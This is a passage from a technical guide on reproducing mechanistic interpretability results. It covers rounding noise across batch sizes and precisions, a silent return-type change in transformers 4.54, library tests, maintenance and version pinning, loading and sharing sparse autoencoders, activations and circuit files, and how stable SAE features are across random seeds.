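| Gap between 1 and the next number | 0.0078 | 0.00098 | 0.00000012 |
| PyTorch's default relative tolerance | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.0000013 |

drisspg (2025) tried to derive these defaults from the precision of each format and couldn't find a clear rule behind them. They are too strict for activations from a whole forward pass. In Khatri's bf16 runs of Gemma, the median entry differed by four steps of the format between batch sizes. Four steps are between 1.6% and 3.1% of an entry's value, so roughly half the entries would fail the test although nothing was wrong.

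It is better to measure the noise before setting a tolerance. A team can run the same prompts at two batch sizes, calculate the relative distance between the two runs at each layer and position, and set the tolerance somewhat above the largest value. If others will repeat the work on different hardware, the test should include more than one kind of setup. For example, *TOPLOC* (2025), which presents a method for checking which model a remote server ran, compares the 128 largest values of the last layer across GPU types, numbers of GPUs and attention kernels, and reports the worst errors.

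Repeating the comparison in fp32 helps to distinguish rounding from a real bug. For Gemma, the distance between results at different batch sizes fell from 0.0049 in bf16 to 0.0000005 in fp32. A difference caused by the wrong layer, token position or weight processing would stay about the same size. The test requires the GPU to be using full fp32. Many Nvidia GPUs have a faster mode called TF32, which uses only ten binary digits after the leading one. PyTorch leaves it off for matrix multiplication by default, but other code may turn it on.

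### Which settings help

Setting a random seed doesn't control the order of addition. `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` makes PyTorch avoid operations that can vary between identical runs, but Khatri points out that it doesn't make kernels batch-invariant. The simplest remedy for most experiments is to keep the batch size, padding, GPU type, number of GPUs, attention kernel and software versions fixed. Small models such as GPT-2 can run in fp32 with little extra time or memory. For larger models, setting `torch.backends.cuda.matmul.allow_bf16_reduced_precision_reduction` to `False` stops PyTorch from rounding intermediate totals to 16 bits.

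*CoRun* suggests padding every batch to the same shape when the number of prompts varies. Most of the kernels it examined gave a token the same result wherever it was in the batch, as long as the shape stayed the same.

In patching experiments, the clean and patched runs should use the same batch shape. If a researcher saves activations one prompt at a time and then patches 32 prompts together, rounding noise becomes part of the measured effect. The researcher can measure this noise by replacing an activation with its own saved value, which should have no effect. In the IOI patching example, the clean and corrupted logit differences were about 7 apart. If the logits were between 16 and 32 in bf16, one rounding step would change the patching score by about 0.018, so a smaller effect on a single prompt could be rounding error.

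For studies of generated text, the team should save the token IDs from the original run and feed them back in as a fixed prompt, so that later runs differ only by rounding.

### Which analyses tolerate the noise

Probes on prompts usually tolerate this noise if few examples are close to the decision boundary. Averages over many prompts should too, because rounding errors tend to cancel, although the averages still vary with the choice of prompts. Nearest-neighbour methods are more sensitive to it. When Khatri changed the batch size in bf16, the sets of ten nearest neighbours at the end of the prompt had a median overlap of only 0.95, even though the overall geometry barely changed.

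Small numerical differences can also change the result of any analysis that uses a cut-off, if a value is close to it. An SAE feature may be active in one run and inactive in the next, or a circuit search may keep a head in one run and drop it in the next. Publishing the scores along with the final list lets a second team check whether a disagreement involves only such borderline cases.

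## Versions, tests and maintenance

Updates to the underlying software can also change an experiment. Hugging Face's transformers package went from version 4.54.0 to 4.56.1 in less than two months. Some updates make old code crash, which alerts the researcher to the problem, but others let it finish running while operating on a different tensor than before.

### The transformers 4.54 case

Hugging Face released version 4.54.0 on 25 July 2025 (*release notes*, 2025). Before then, the code for a Llama layer handled users' requests for attention weights, and the layer returned a tuple so that it could include those weights with the activation. Hugging Face wanted shorter, more readable model files, so it moved this work out of the layers. In the current design, described in Hugging Face's *model output tracing*, a separate utility uses forward hooks to collect the layers' outputs. The layers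 no longer needed the tuple, so Llama and Qwen layers began to return a plain tensor.

Requesting hidden states in the documented way still worked, but researchers who read a layer's output directly got a different object than before. The full release notes, in Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, do not include this among the six breaking changes they list. They mention the clean-up only as a refactor that keeps the functionality.

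Suppose a researcher tests a sentiment probe on layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. The test set has 100 short film reviews, 50 of them positive, and the tokenizer pads each on the left to 16 tokens.

```python
layer = model.model.layers[5]
with model.trace(reviews):
    resid = layer.output[0].save()

scores = resid[..., -1, :] @ probe
accuracy = ((scores > 0) == labels).float().mean()
```

| | Layer returns a tuple | Layer returns a tensor |
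|---|---|---|
| `layer.output[0]` | activations for all reviews, 100 × 16 × 4,096 | activations for the first review, 16 × 4,096 |
| `scores` | 100 numbers | one number |
| `accuracy` | share of reviews the probe gets right | share of labels that match its verdict on the first review |

In the second case, PyTorch compares the single score with all 100 labels and raises no error. The accuracy is exactly 50% whichever label the probe predicts for the first review, so the researcher might conclude that layer 5 contains no information about sentiment. A quick check on one review would miss the fault, because both versions give the right answer when the first review is the only one in the batch.

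Code that has to run on both versions can check the type first:

```python
out = layer.output
resid = out[0] if isinstance(out, tuple) else out
```

The same change also broke an example from the chip company NVIDIA, but with a visible error. The example replaces Llama's layers with NVIDIA's own, which still returned a tuple when Hugging Face's code expected a tensor. sbhavani (2026) fixed this in *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57*, merged six months after the release of 4.54.0. sbhavani gives 4.57 as the first affected version, whereas Dumas gives 4.54, so printing the output's type is safer than relying on a version number.

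Later releases have changed other internals. Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 5.0.0* describes a way to merge the query, key and value layers into one module while loading the weights. A hook on the separate query layer would then have nothing to attach to. Hugging Face's *Release v5.6.0* lists a change inside the attention module as breaking. Activation values can also change between versions. In the forum post *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions*, a user runs one script on DistilGPT-2 under two sets of package versions and gets different hidden states. The prompt is mostly padding, so the real tokens' activations may not differ.

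### What a version number promises

Under semantic versioning, a version number such as 4.54.0 has three parts. Maintainers raise the first when they break the public interface, the second when they add features and the third when they fix bugs. These rules usually don't cover internal details. Curated Transformers, another library of transformer models, notes in *API Compatibility* that Python makes nearly every part of a project visible, but its compatibility policy covers only the documented parts. Interpretability code often depends on undocumented parts, such as a layer's return type. Hugging Face's version numbers are even less reliable, since it classed 4.54.0 as a minor release despite listing six breaking changes.

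TransformerLens raised its version to 3.0 because it was removing parts of its public interface. It kept other old features working for the time being, which gives users time to update their code:

| Change in version 3.0 | Effect on older code |
|---|---|
| Removal of `cache_all` and the `move_model` option, both deprecated since 2.0 | code that uses them needs rewriting |
| No `n_devices`, `move_to_device`, `first_n_layers` or `n_ctx` when loading a TransformerBridge | code that uses them can't simply switch to the new class |
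| `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` becomes `blocks.0.hook_in` | the old name works as an alias throughout version 3 |
| `gpt2` becomes `openai-community/gpt2` | the short name works in version 3 but prints a warning |
| TransformerBridge keeps the raw weights | code runs, but many activations differ |

Only the last of these changes is likely to alter a result without warning. Jonah Larson, the main maintainer, promises that code written for 3.0 will keep working throughout version 3. This promise covers only whether the code runs, so its results can still change if a default does. TransformerLens' *Releases*, for example, lists a change to `prepend_bos` in version 2.11.0, a minor release. This setting controls whether the library adds a beginning-of-sequence token.

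Larson expects to keep the hook-name aliases through version 3 but may remove them in version 4, because they take work to maintain. Code that uses an old name should then fail with an error. Code that selects hooks by pattern, such as every name ending in `hook_resid_pre`, could match nothing and record nothing without raising an error.

### What the libraries test

Hugging Face's *Writing model tests* describes a system that generates more than 100 tests per model, covering features such as saving, text generation and training. A refactor that doesn't change a model's predictions can pass all of these tests and still break a researcher's hooks.

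nnterp runs its checks on the user's own machine each time it loads a model. They therefore apply to the versions the user has installed, which is how they could catch the 4.54 change on its first day. Dumas lists four:

| Check | A fault it can catch | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs have the expected shape | mistaking a tensor for a tuple | reading layer 6 instead of layer 5 |
| Attention probabilities sum to 1 | reading the scores before the softmax | returning the heads in the wrong order |
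| Interventions affect the output | editing a copy that the model never uses | editing the wrong position |
| Skipping a layer preserves causality | a skip that changes earlier layers | an error inside a layer |

Dumas doesn't define the causality check. Presumably it passes a layer's input on as its output and confirms that only later activations change.

nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* adds that a model may transform its attention probabilities again between the point where nnterp reads them and the point where the model uses them. Users can print the model's source code to see exactly where the hook sits. nnterp also prints a warning if nobody has tested it with the installed versions of NNsight and transformers, and users can then run the full tests themselves, on small toy models if they prefer. Setting `allow_dispatch=False`, which delays loading the weights, turns some of the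 checks off.

TransformerBridge has a verification suite that compares each adapter's outputs with those of the Hugging Face model it wraps. Contributors must run it when they add an adapter, and the results go into the public table of supported models. A mismatch reveals a mistake in the parts that the bridge computes itself. But a hook can point to the wrong tensor without changing the output, as long as nobody edits that tensor. The different meanings of `hook_pre` in Llama and Qwen2, for instance, would not affect the logits. The comparison also can't detect an error in Hugging Face's code, since both outputs would reflect it.

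TransformerLens' *Tests* lists the models stored for automatic testing, which are mostly small ones such as GPT-2, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. Two tests of the Qwen3 mixture-of-experts adapter need the real weights, so someone has to run them by hand. On Macs with Apple chips, a bug in PyTorch or Hugging Face's code produces invalid logits when the model caches keys and values, so the affected tests don't run there.

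In June 2026, TransformerLens' contributor guide, *Contributing*, included a warning that the acceptance tests for HookedTransformer were quarantined, meaning the project had switched them off. These tests run complete models end to end. Without them, according to the guide, changes to the class go in "essentially untested at the acceptance level". The May version of the guide has no such warning. The project lists three whole files as quarantined and calls this a significant gap and a priority to fix.

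The reason given is test pollution, where one test changes something another relies on. For example, if a test edits a shared model's weights, every later test runs on the edited weights.

TransformerLens' tests ran 77% of the code for its HookedTransformer class, according to an April 2025 report, *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%*. By 9 May 2026, the project reported 66%. It doesn't explain the drop, and code that runs during a test can still be wrong. Older papers used this class, so when reproducing one, it is safer to use the version the paper used than a 2026 release, which may behave differently.

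### A ladder of tests for an experiment

Researchers can run their own tests in order from the simplest to the most demanding, and stop to investigate at the first failure. The IOI prompts and GPT-2 small work well for this because both are small and there are published numbers to compare with.

| Test | What should happen | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | two prompts of 16 tokens give a residual stream of 2 × 16 × 768 | it may come from the wrong layer |
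| Logits | log probabilities match those of the Hugging Face model without the toolkit | hooks may read the wrong tensors |
| Activations | the residual stream matches Hugging Face's hidden states | edits may not reach the model |
| Known intervention | copying the whole clean stream into the corrupted run gives the clean logits | the experiment may use the wrong head or position |
| Known finding | the logit differences match Nanda's 4.276 and −2.738 | the original may contain the same mistake |

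Results should match only to within the rounding noise measured for that setup. For the activation test, the toolkit has to use raw weights. The test also has to treat the last hidden state separately, because Hugging Face records it after the final normalisation in GPT-2 and Llama. Reproducing Nanda's numbers also requires the same beginning-of-sequence setting as his notebook.

The known intervention takes only a few lines in TransformerLens:

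```python
name = "blocks.5.hook_resid_post"
clean_logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(clean_prompts)

def restore(resid, hook):
    return cache[name]

patched_logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    corrupted_prompts, fwd_hooks=[(name, restore)])
```

The later layers depend on the earlier ones only through the residual stream, so `patched_logits` should equal `clean_logits` once the code has replaced the stream at every position. Each list should contain at least two different prompts so that an error in batch handling shows up.

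Different tests catch different faults. The shape test catches the 4.54 change. HookedTransformer's default weight processing passes the shape and log-probability tests but fails the activation test. If the researcher forgets the `return` in the hook function, the known-intervention test is the first to fail, because the model continues with the corrupted stream. The notebook that describes ablating head 7 but ablates head 8 would pass all of these tests, since the library correctly runs the code as written. Only a comparison with the published loss would expose the error.

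A team could run all five tests on GPT-2 after every update. A newly released model may have no known finding to check, but the other four tests still apply.

### Fixing the versions

Many projects require only a minimum version of each package, so a new installation gets the newest compatible release. Some don't specify a version. An older copy of the TransformerLens demo notebook installs the library from its GitHub repository, so the same notebook can run on different code from one day to the next.

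Pinning a package means requiring one exact version, such as `transformers==4.53.0`. If only the main packages are pinned, their dependencies can still change. A lockfile records the exact version of every package in the environment, including those the researcher never installed directly. TransformerLens switched to a tool called uv to manage its lockfile in version 3.0, and contributors set up their environment with `uv sync`. But people who install TransformerLens as an ordinary package don't get its lockfile, so a paper's repository needs its own.

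A container packages the operating system's libraries along with the Python environment. It still uses the host machine's GPU and driver, so results can still differ numerically between GPUs. Researchers should publish the finished image as well as the recipe for building it, because a recipe that installs the latest packages can produce a different environment later. TransformerLens provides a container for its developers, and research groups can provide one for an experiment.

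None of this fixes the model. Hugging Face stores each model in a repository whose owner can update the weights, tokenizer or settings without changing the model's name. Every update has its own commit hash, and the loading function accepts it:

```python
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "openai-community/gpt2", revision=commit_hash)
```

The tokenizer has a separate loading call, which needs the same `revision` argument. If an interpretability library has no `revision` option but can load files from disk, the researcher can download the files at that commit and load the local copy.

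Pinned environments also become outdated. An old version of PyTorch may not support a new GPU, and an old version of transformers can't load a model released after it. It makes sense to keep the pinned environment for the published result and test the code separately on current versions before extending the work.

### Who maintains the libraries, and who pays

At least three people have been in charge of TransformerLens. Neel Nanda created it, but he had not been involved for some time by 2025, when its maintainer, Bryce Meyer, sought funding on Manifund. Meyer requested $10,000 for two months of his work on TransformerBridge and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. The full goal of $30,000 would have paid for Meyer to manage the library for the rest of the year.

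A supporter commented that over 500 public GitHub repositories relied on the package, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and METR. Nanda had suggested the application and funded two months himself. He disclosed that several of his projects would benefit, though he had no financial interest. Meyer later reported that full-time development was funded until the end of the year.

Larson took over in February 2026 because Meyer needed to step back. Larson is a software engineer with ten years' professional experience who had worked with Meyer before. He began contributing in autumn 2025, so the two overlapped for some months. He credits Meyer with designing much of version 3 and helping him finish it. In his announcement, Larson doesn't mention any funding for his own work or say whether the end of Meyer's funding contributed to the change.

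To keep up with new models, Larson is building a tool that uses the AI model Claude to draft architecture adapters. This could reduce the work, but someone still has to check that each hook points to the right tensor, and comparing outputs is not enough to confirm this.

Other libraries have different backing. NDIF runs on publicly funded hardware, while Hugging Face, a company, develops transformers for a much wider group of users than interpretability researchers. nnterp began with a single-author paper. Its documentation, including *NNsight Utils*, now also appears on the NDIF team's site, so its future may depend less on one person.

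If a library loses its maintainers, nobody fixes newly discovered bugs or adapts it to new versions of Python, and researchers can't easily test findings made with it on later models. Papers that used the library don't become wrong, though, and a pinned copy may run for years. One small-scale way to cope is to switch libraries. The TransformerLens demo notebook describes the visualisation library PySvelte as unmaintained and uses circuitsvis instead, keeping PySvelte only as a backup.

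TransformerLens plans to remove the HookedTransformer class in its next major release. Code for papers that used the class will then need either a pinned older release or a port to TransformerBridge. A port is much easier to check while the old code still runs, so a team can save the prompts' token IDs, a few activations and the final scores from HookedTransformer now and compare the new version with them later. For a result that others rely on, it is also worth rewriting the central measurement with plain PyTorch hooks, so that checking it doesn't depend on any one interpretability library.

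## Sharing autoencoders, activations and circuits

To reproduce a result, a second team often needs the first team's files as well as its code. Training a decent sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes hours on one GPU, according to SAELens, the most widely used SAE library, but a new training run won't produce the same features. Activation datasets can fill whole disks, and repeating the search that found a circuit may produce a different one. Researchers share all three, and each file is only useful with a record of how they made it.

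### Loading a sparse autoencoder

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. For an activation $x$ it computes

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The entries of $z$ are the feature activations, and nearly all of them are zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature contributes. The reconstruction error is the distance between $\hat{x}$ and $x$.

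The code below, adapted from SAELens' *Usage Guide*, loads Google's Gemma 2 2B and an SAE with about 16,000 features for its residual stream after layer 12:

```python
from sae_lens import SAE, HookedSAETransformer

suite = "gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical"
layer_12_sae = "layer_12/width_16k/canonical"

model = HookedSAETransformer.from_pretrained_no_processing("gemma-2-2b")
sae = SAE.from_pretrained(release=suite, sae_id=layer_12_sae)
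logits, cache = model.run_with_cache_with_saes(tokens, saes=[sae])
features = cache["blocks.12.hook_resid_post.hook_sae_acts_post"]
```

Any tensor of width 2,304 will pass through this SAE without an error, whether or not it resembles the activations that the SAE learned from. The user therefore has to match the training conditions by hand:

| What must match | SAELens setting | A mismatch that raises no error |
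|---|---|---|
| Model and revision | `model_name` | instruction-tuned weights with an SAE for the base model |
| Hook point | `hook_name` | the output of layer 8 instead of its input |
| Weight processing | `model_from_pretrained_kwargs` | centred activations with an SAE that expects raw ones |
| Activation scaling | `normalize_activations` | activations too large for the SAE's thresholds |
| Context length | `context_size` | position 2,000 with an SAE that saw only 256 positions |
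| Beginning-of-sequence token | `prepend_bos` | prompts without the token, or with two |
| Data | `dataset_path` | computer code with an SAE that learned from children's stories |
| Precision | `dtype` | bf16 activations with an SAE trained on fp32 ones |

After loading an SAE, users can read the model name, hook name and context length from `sae.cfg.metadata`. For SAEs trained with SAELens, the remaining settings are in `cfg.json` in the SAE's Hugging Face repository. Uploaders should add the model's commit hash, and users should record the commit of the SAE repository.

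SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* warns that SAEs often train badly in bf16, for reasons the developers don't know. It also explains that SAELens saves BatchTopK SAEs as JumpReLU SAEs, so the shared SAE differs from the one in training. During training, a BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest feature activations across a whole batch, so one prompt's features depend on the other prompts. The saved JumpReLU SAE compares each feature's activation with a fixed threshold, which removes that dependence.

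Some published instructions for loading SAEs are out of date. Since version 6, `SAE.from_pretrained` returns only the SAE, without the configuration and table of feature frequencies it used to include. The old three-part form still runs but prints a warning, according to SAELens. The page for dams2005's *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* still shows that form, with placeholders for the names of the release and the SAE. Retraining from an old configuration is riskier because version 6 removed several training options and raised the default JumpReLU bandwidth, which affects how the thresholds learn, from 0.001 to 0.05. A configuration that relied on the old default would now train a different SAE.

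### How one mismatch raises the error

SAELens advises loading models without weight processing, because most SAEs learned from raw activations and TransformerLens's default processing "may break your SAE". A toy SAE with a single feature shows how. Suppose it learned from the raw residual stream of a LayerNorm model such as GPT-2, where a typical activation is (3, 1, 2, 2). The decoder bias is $b=(2,2,2,2)$, the feature's direction is $(1,-1,0,0)$, and

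$$z=\max\left(0,\ \tfrac12\big[(x_1-b_1)-(x_2-b_2)\big]\right),\qquad \hat{x}=b+z\,(1,-1,0,0).$$

| | Raw weights | Centred writing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Activation $x$ | (3, 1, 2, 2) | (1, −1, 0, 0) |
| Feature activation $z$ | 1 | 1 |
| Reconstruction $\hat{x}$ | (3, 1, 2, 2) | (3, 1, 2, 2) |
| Squared error | 0 | 16 |

The decoder bias adds back a mean that the processed model has removed. The SAE's squared error is therefore far higher than the 2 it would have if it returned only zeros. The feature's activation is correct only because its two encoder weights cancel.

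Checking the model's predictions wouldn't reveal this fault. If the researcher puts the reconstruction back into the model, the next LayerNorm subtracts the surplus mean and the predictions are still correct. SAELens also has a `use_error_term` option that adds the reconstruction error back to the SAE's output. With this option on and no feature edited, the model behaves exactly as it would without the SAE, even if the user has loaded an SAE for the wrong layer.

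It is better to measure the error directly on a few thousand tokens and compare it with the figure the SAE's authors report:

```python
x = acts[:, 1:].flatten(0, 1)    # leaves out the first token
unexplained = (x - sae(x)).pow(2).sum() / (x - x.mean(0)).pow(2).sum()
```

A normalised reconstruction error near 0 is good, and a value above 1 means the SAE does worse than always predicting the average activation. The first token needs separate treatment because many SAEs were not trained on its activation, which is often far larger than those of other tokens. One recent team removed beginning-of-sequence tokens from its training data and dropped every activation more than ten times the reference size.

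### Public suites, feature pages and attribution graphs

The SAE in the example belongs to Gemma Scope, a suite that Google DeepMind released in 2024 for its Gemma 2 models. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 models. HookedTransformer doesn't support Gemma 3, so SAELens users load it through SAETransformerBridge, which builds on TransformerLens 3 and doesn't process weights by default. SAELens still labels this class as beta and recommends the older class for GPT-2 and Gemma 2.

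The suites contain several SAEs for the same layer, which differ in width and in how many features are active at once. The SAELens example for Gemma Scope 2 uses the identifier `layer_17_width_16k_l0_medium`, where "l0" refers to the number of active features. The identifier in the Gemma Scope example is labelled only "canonical", so a paper that uses it should add the average number of active features. SAELens can also load SAEs from other libraries if someone writes a loader, and a SAELens SAE is an ordinary PyTorch module that accepts activations from any source.

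Neuronpedia is a website where each feature of a public SAE has its own page, showing the texts that activate it most and usually a description written by a language model. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) compares libraries and lists SAELens as covering SAE training but not feature interpretation, and Neuronpedia as covering interpretation but not training. A paper that cites a feature has to give the model, the SAE and the feature's index, because feature 1,000 in a 16,000-feature SAE is unrelated to feature 1,000 in a larger one. It should also date any description it quotes, because a newer language model may describe the same feature differently.

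Anthropic's circuit-tracer produces a third kind of object, the attribution graph. For a single prompt, the graph shows which features were active and the estimated contribution of each to later features and to the predicted token. The features come from transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. The graph also has nodes for the input tokens, the output logits and whatever the transcoders fail to reconstruct. When Anthropic released the library in 2025, it worked with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and users could view, annotate and share their graphs on Neuronpedia. Reproducing a graph requires the same transcoders, because a different set would give different features for the same prompt.

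### Whether another seed finds the same features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of an MLP in Pythia 160M. Each had 32,768 features, and both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random seed for the initial weights differed.

The features of an SAE have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose matched features between SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7, and 42% of features met this standard. Among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of one SAE's features had no match in any of the other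 eight.

SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared 30% of their features. More features or more simultaneously active features lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. The older ReLU SAEs agreed better across seeds than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active. These effects of size and type may explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller ReLU SAEs, found more than 90% of features in common.

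Some unmatched features were still interpretable. The SAE trained from one seed had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of this feature predicted its activity well (a score of 0.865 out of 1). Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues replied in June 2026 with *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, which examines what the unstable features contribute. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder vector with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. Most features reappeared in nearly all of the other SAEs, and most of the rest in almost none.

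This result is compatible with the 42%, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and half as many features, and they didn't require the encoder vectors to match. Allowing several features to share one partner made little difference. When they switched to one-to-one pairing, the set of matched features overlapped 98% with the original.

They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this, the team switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but switching off the unstable ones still worsened the reconstruction much less. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones.

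The unstable features of different seeds also lay in much the same subspace. In three dimensions, for example, one SAE might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another

$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2),\qquad \tfrac13(2,-1,2).$$

Both sets consist of three perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space. But no vector in one set has a similarity above 0.67 to any vector in the other, so at a threshold of 0.7 the two SAEs have no matching vectors. If the data don't favour either set, the seed determines which one the SAE learns. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in synthetic data, where SAEs recovered the right subspace but not the individual directions built into it.

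The amount of training data matters as well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's pairing method. The results for Gemma 2 2B were:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner in both pairings | BatchTopK: shared at 0.7 | ReLU: shared at 0.7 |
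|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 47.3% |

At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but most features were not. A match between two features is also weak evidence on its own that they respond to the same thing. In one pair that both pairings agreed on, with a similarity of about 0.5, the feature from the 5-million-token autoencoder responded to medical words and its partner to mathematical expressions and code.

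These figures do not measure agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds. Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same index in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely unless both runs began from the same initial weights. SAEs trained from independent seeds might agree less. The comparison also lacks a second SAE trained on 500 million tokens with a new seed, so it is unclear how far below 100% the highest expected agreement is.

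Two teams that use the same Gemma Scope SAE and report on the same feature are measuring the same quantity, so one can check whether the other's ablation had the claimed effect. If each had trained its own SAE, the second team might have found no such feature and learned nothing about the first team's result. But agreement between them doesn't show that the model uses that feature as a unit, since both relied on the same SAE training run. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. They suspect that another group's success in matching features between neighbouring Gemma 2 layers depended on this.

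How much SAE differences across random seeds matter depends on the claim. If ablating a direction changes the model's answer, that result holds regardless of which SAE supplied the direction. A claim that the model has a separate feature for legal citations needs checking with at least a second seed, and a count of the model's features needs many. A convincing description on a feature page can't replace this check. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which even SAEs for transformers with random weights received plausible descriptions.

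### Storing activations or recomputing them

One million tokens at a width of 4,096, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, take up

$$1{,}000{,}000\times4{,}096\times2\text{ bytes}\approx8.2\text{ GB}$$

per layer in bf16, and about 262 GB for all 32 layers. In fp32, both figures double. These totals include only the residual stream, once per layer.

The activations used to train an SAE take up far more space than the SAE itself. For a single layer of Gemma 2 2B, activations for the 500 million tokens in Ghosh and colleagues' reference runs would need 2.3 TB, while a 16,000-feature SAE is a file of about 300 MB. They therefore generated the activations during training and discarded each after one use. SAELens can also save activations to disk and upload them to Hugging Face, which is useful for training many SAEs with different settings on the same data. According to SAELens, the options shared by the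 saving and training steps must be identical.

Researchers can instead publish the information needed to regenerate the activations: the token IDs, the model's commit hash, the hook point and the software environment. One million token IDs take up 4 MB at four bytes each.

| | Stored activations | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Size for 32 layers | 262 GB | a few megabytes |
| What the user needs | disk space and a fast connection | the model, a GPU and a working environment |
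| Agreement with the original | identical bits | equal up to rounding |
| Using another hook point | impossible unless someone saved it | a small change to the code |
| If the model is withdrawn | still usable | useless |

Recomputing activations is often faster than downloading them. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so running Llama 3.1 8B on a million tokens takes about 16 quadrillion operations. A GPU that sustains 200 trillion operations per second would finish in 80 seconds, while downloading the 262 GB of activations at one gigabit per second would take 35 minutes.

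The recipe should include token IDs as well as the text, because the same text can produce different inputs. In one SAELens example, the tokenizing tool splits text into rows of 128 tokens, with a beginning-of-sequence token at the start of each row and an end-of-sequence token between documents. A different row length would change the position and context of most words.

For most studies, the best choice is to share instructions for recomputing the activations, plus a small sample of them. One thousand tokens at all 32 layers take up 262 MB, which is enough for a second team to confirm that its recomputed activations match before continuing. Storing all the activations makes sense if the model might become unavailable, if rounding could push a value across a sharp cut-off in the analysis, or if the intended users have no GPU.

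Storing SAE features instead of activations saves a lot of space. With 100 active features per token, and four bytes each for a feature's index and value, a million tokens take 0.8 GB per layer. But this discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and nobody can apply a different SAE to the data later.

### Sharing a circuit

Papers usually present a circuit as a diagram or a list of heads. A second team then has to type the list into its own code and can't see which heads narrowly missed the cut. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a standard file instead. Their library, CircuitKIT, includes 13 algorithms for finding circuits, and all of them save their results as a record called CircuitScores. For the IOI task, two commands create a record and display it:

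```
circuitkit discover -m gpt2 -a eap-ig -t ioi -s 0.3 -o circuit.pt
circuitkit inspect circuit.pt
```

| Field in CircuitScores | Content in this example |
|---|---|
| Task | IOI |
| Model | GPT-2 small |
| Algorithm | EAP-IG, which estimates the effects of patching from gradients |
| Granularity | node, meaning whole heads and MLPs |
| Scores | one number for each of 144 heads and 12 MLPs |
| Configuration | settings for the search, such as a sparsity of 0.3 |

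The record holds a score for every component, so a reader can apply a different cut-off or compare how two circuits rank the components without rerunning the search. Other parts of CircuitKIT can also load the file to test the circuit or prune the model with it.

The configuration matters because some terms are ambiguous. At a sparsity of 0.3, CircuitKIT kept 371 of the 528 heads and MLPs in Llama 3.2 1B, so 0.3 is the share it removed. But a summary for GPT-2 lists a circuit size of 46, close to 30% of that model's 156 components, and the code for that run doesn't set a sparsity. Authors should therefore report how many components they kept. "Neuron" also has two meanings. By default, CircuitKIT scores the 768 residual-stream dimensions that each GPT-2 MLP reads and writes. With another setting, it scores the 3,072 hidden units that most researchers would call neurons.

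A team sharing a record should add the model's commit hash, the exact prompts, and the versions of CircuitKIT and TransformerLens, none of which are in the six fields. CircuitKIT runs on TransformerLens 2, which by default processes weights differently from version 3, and this difference can change the effect of zeroing a head.

The algorithms can find different circuits even when their results are saved in a common format. Seth and colleagues ran six of them on IOI in GPT-2 small and compared each one's 15 highest-scoring components with 15 heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit. EAP-IG recovered nine of those heads. CD-T, which traces contributions forward through the network, recovered none, and its highest-scoring components were mostly MLPs, but its circuit still reproduced the model's behaviour well in both of their faithfulness tests. A single CircuitScores file, like a single SAE,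 therefore records one answer, and others may fit equally well.

CircuitKIT is source-available, so anyone can read the code, but its licence restricts reuse. The licence permits free use for research, evaluation, education and audits, and requires a separate agreement for commercial use. It also prohibits uses that weaken the safety behaviour of deployed models. Seth and colleagues chose these terms because a tool that locates the components behind refusals can also help someone remove them.

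An academic team can therefore rerun a CircuitKIT study for free, while a company that wants to build the same analysis into a product needs permission. Developers also can't assume they may copy CircuitKIT code into a library such as SAELens, whose MIT licence allows commercial use. Seth and colleagues say that models exported from CircuitKIT keep the original model's licence, but give no such rule for CircuitScores files. Authors who want to let anyone use their circuit can publish its component names and scores next to the file, in a plain text table with its own licence.

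## Experimental settings that decide which circuit is found

Two teams can load the same GPT-2 weights into the same version of a library and still find different circuits, because users must choose settings such as what replaces an ablated activation and how many prompts to average over. These choices affect which components a search keeps and how faithful the resulting circuit appears.

### Six choices in every ablation test

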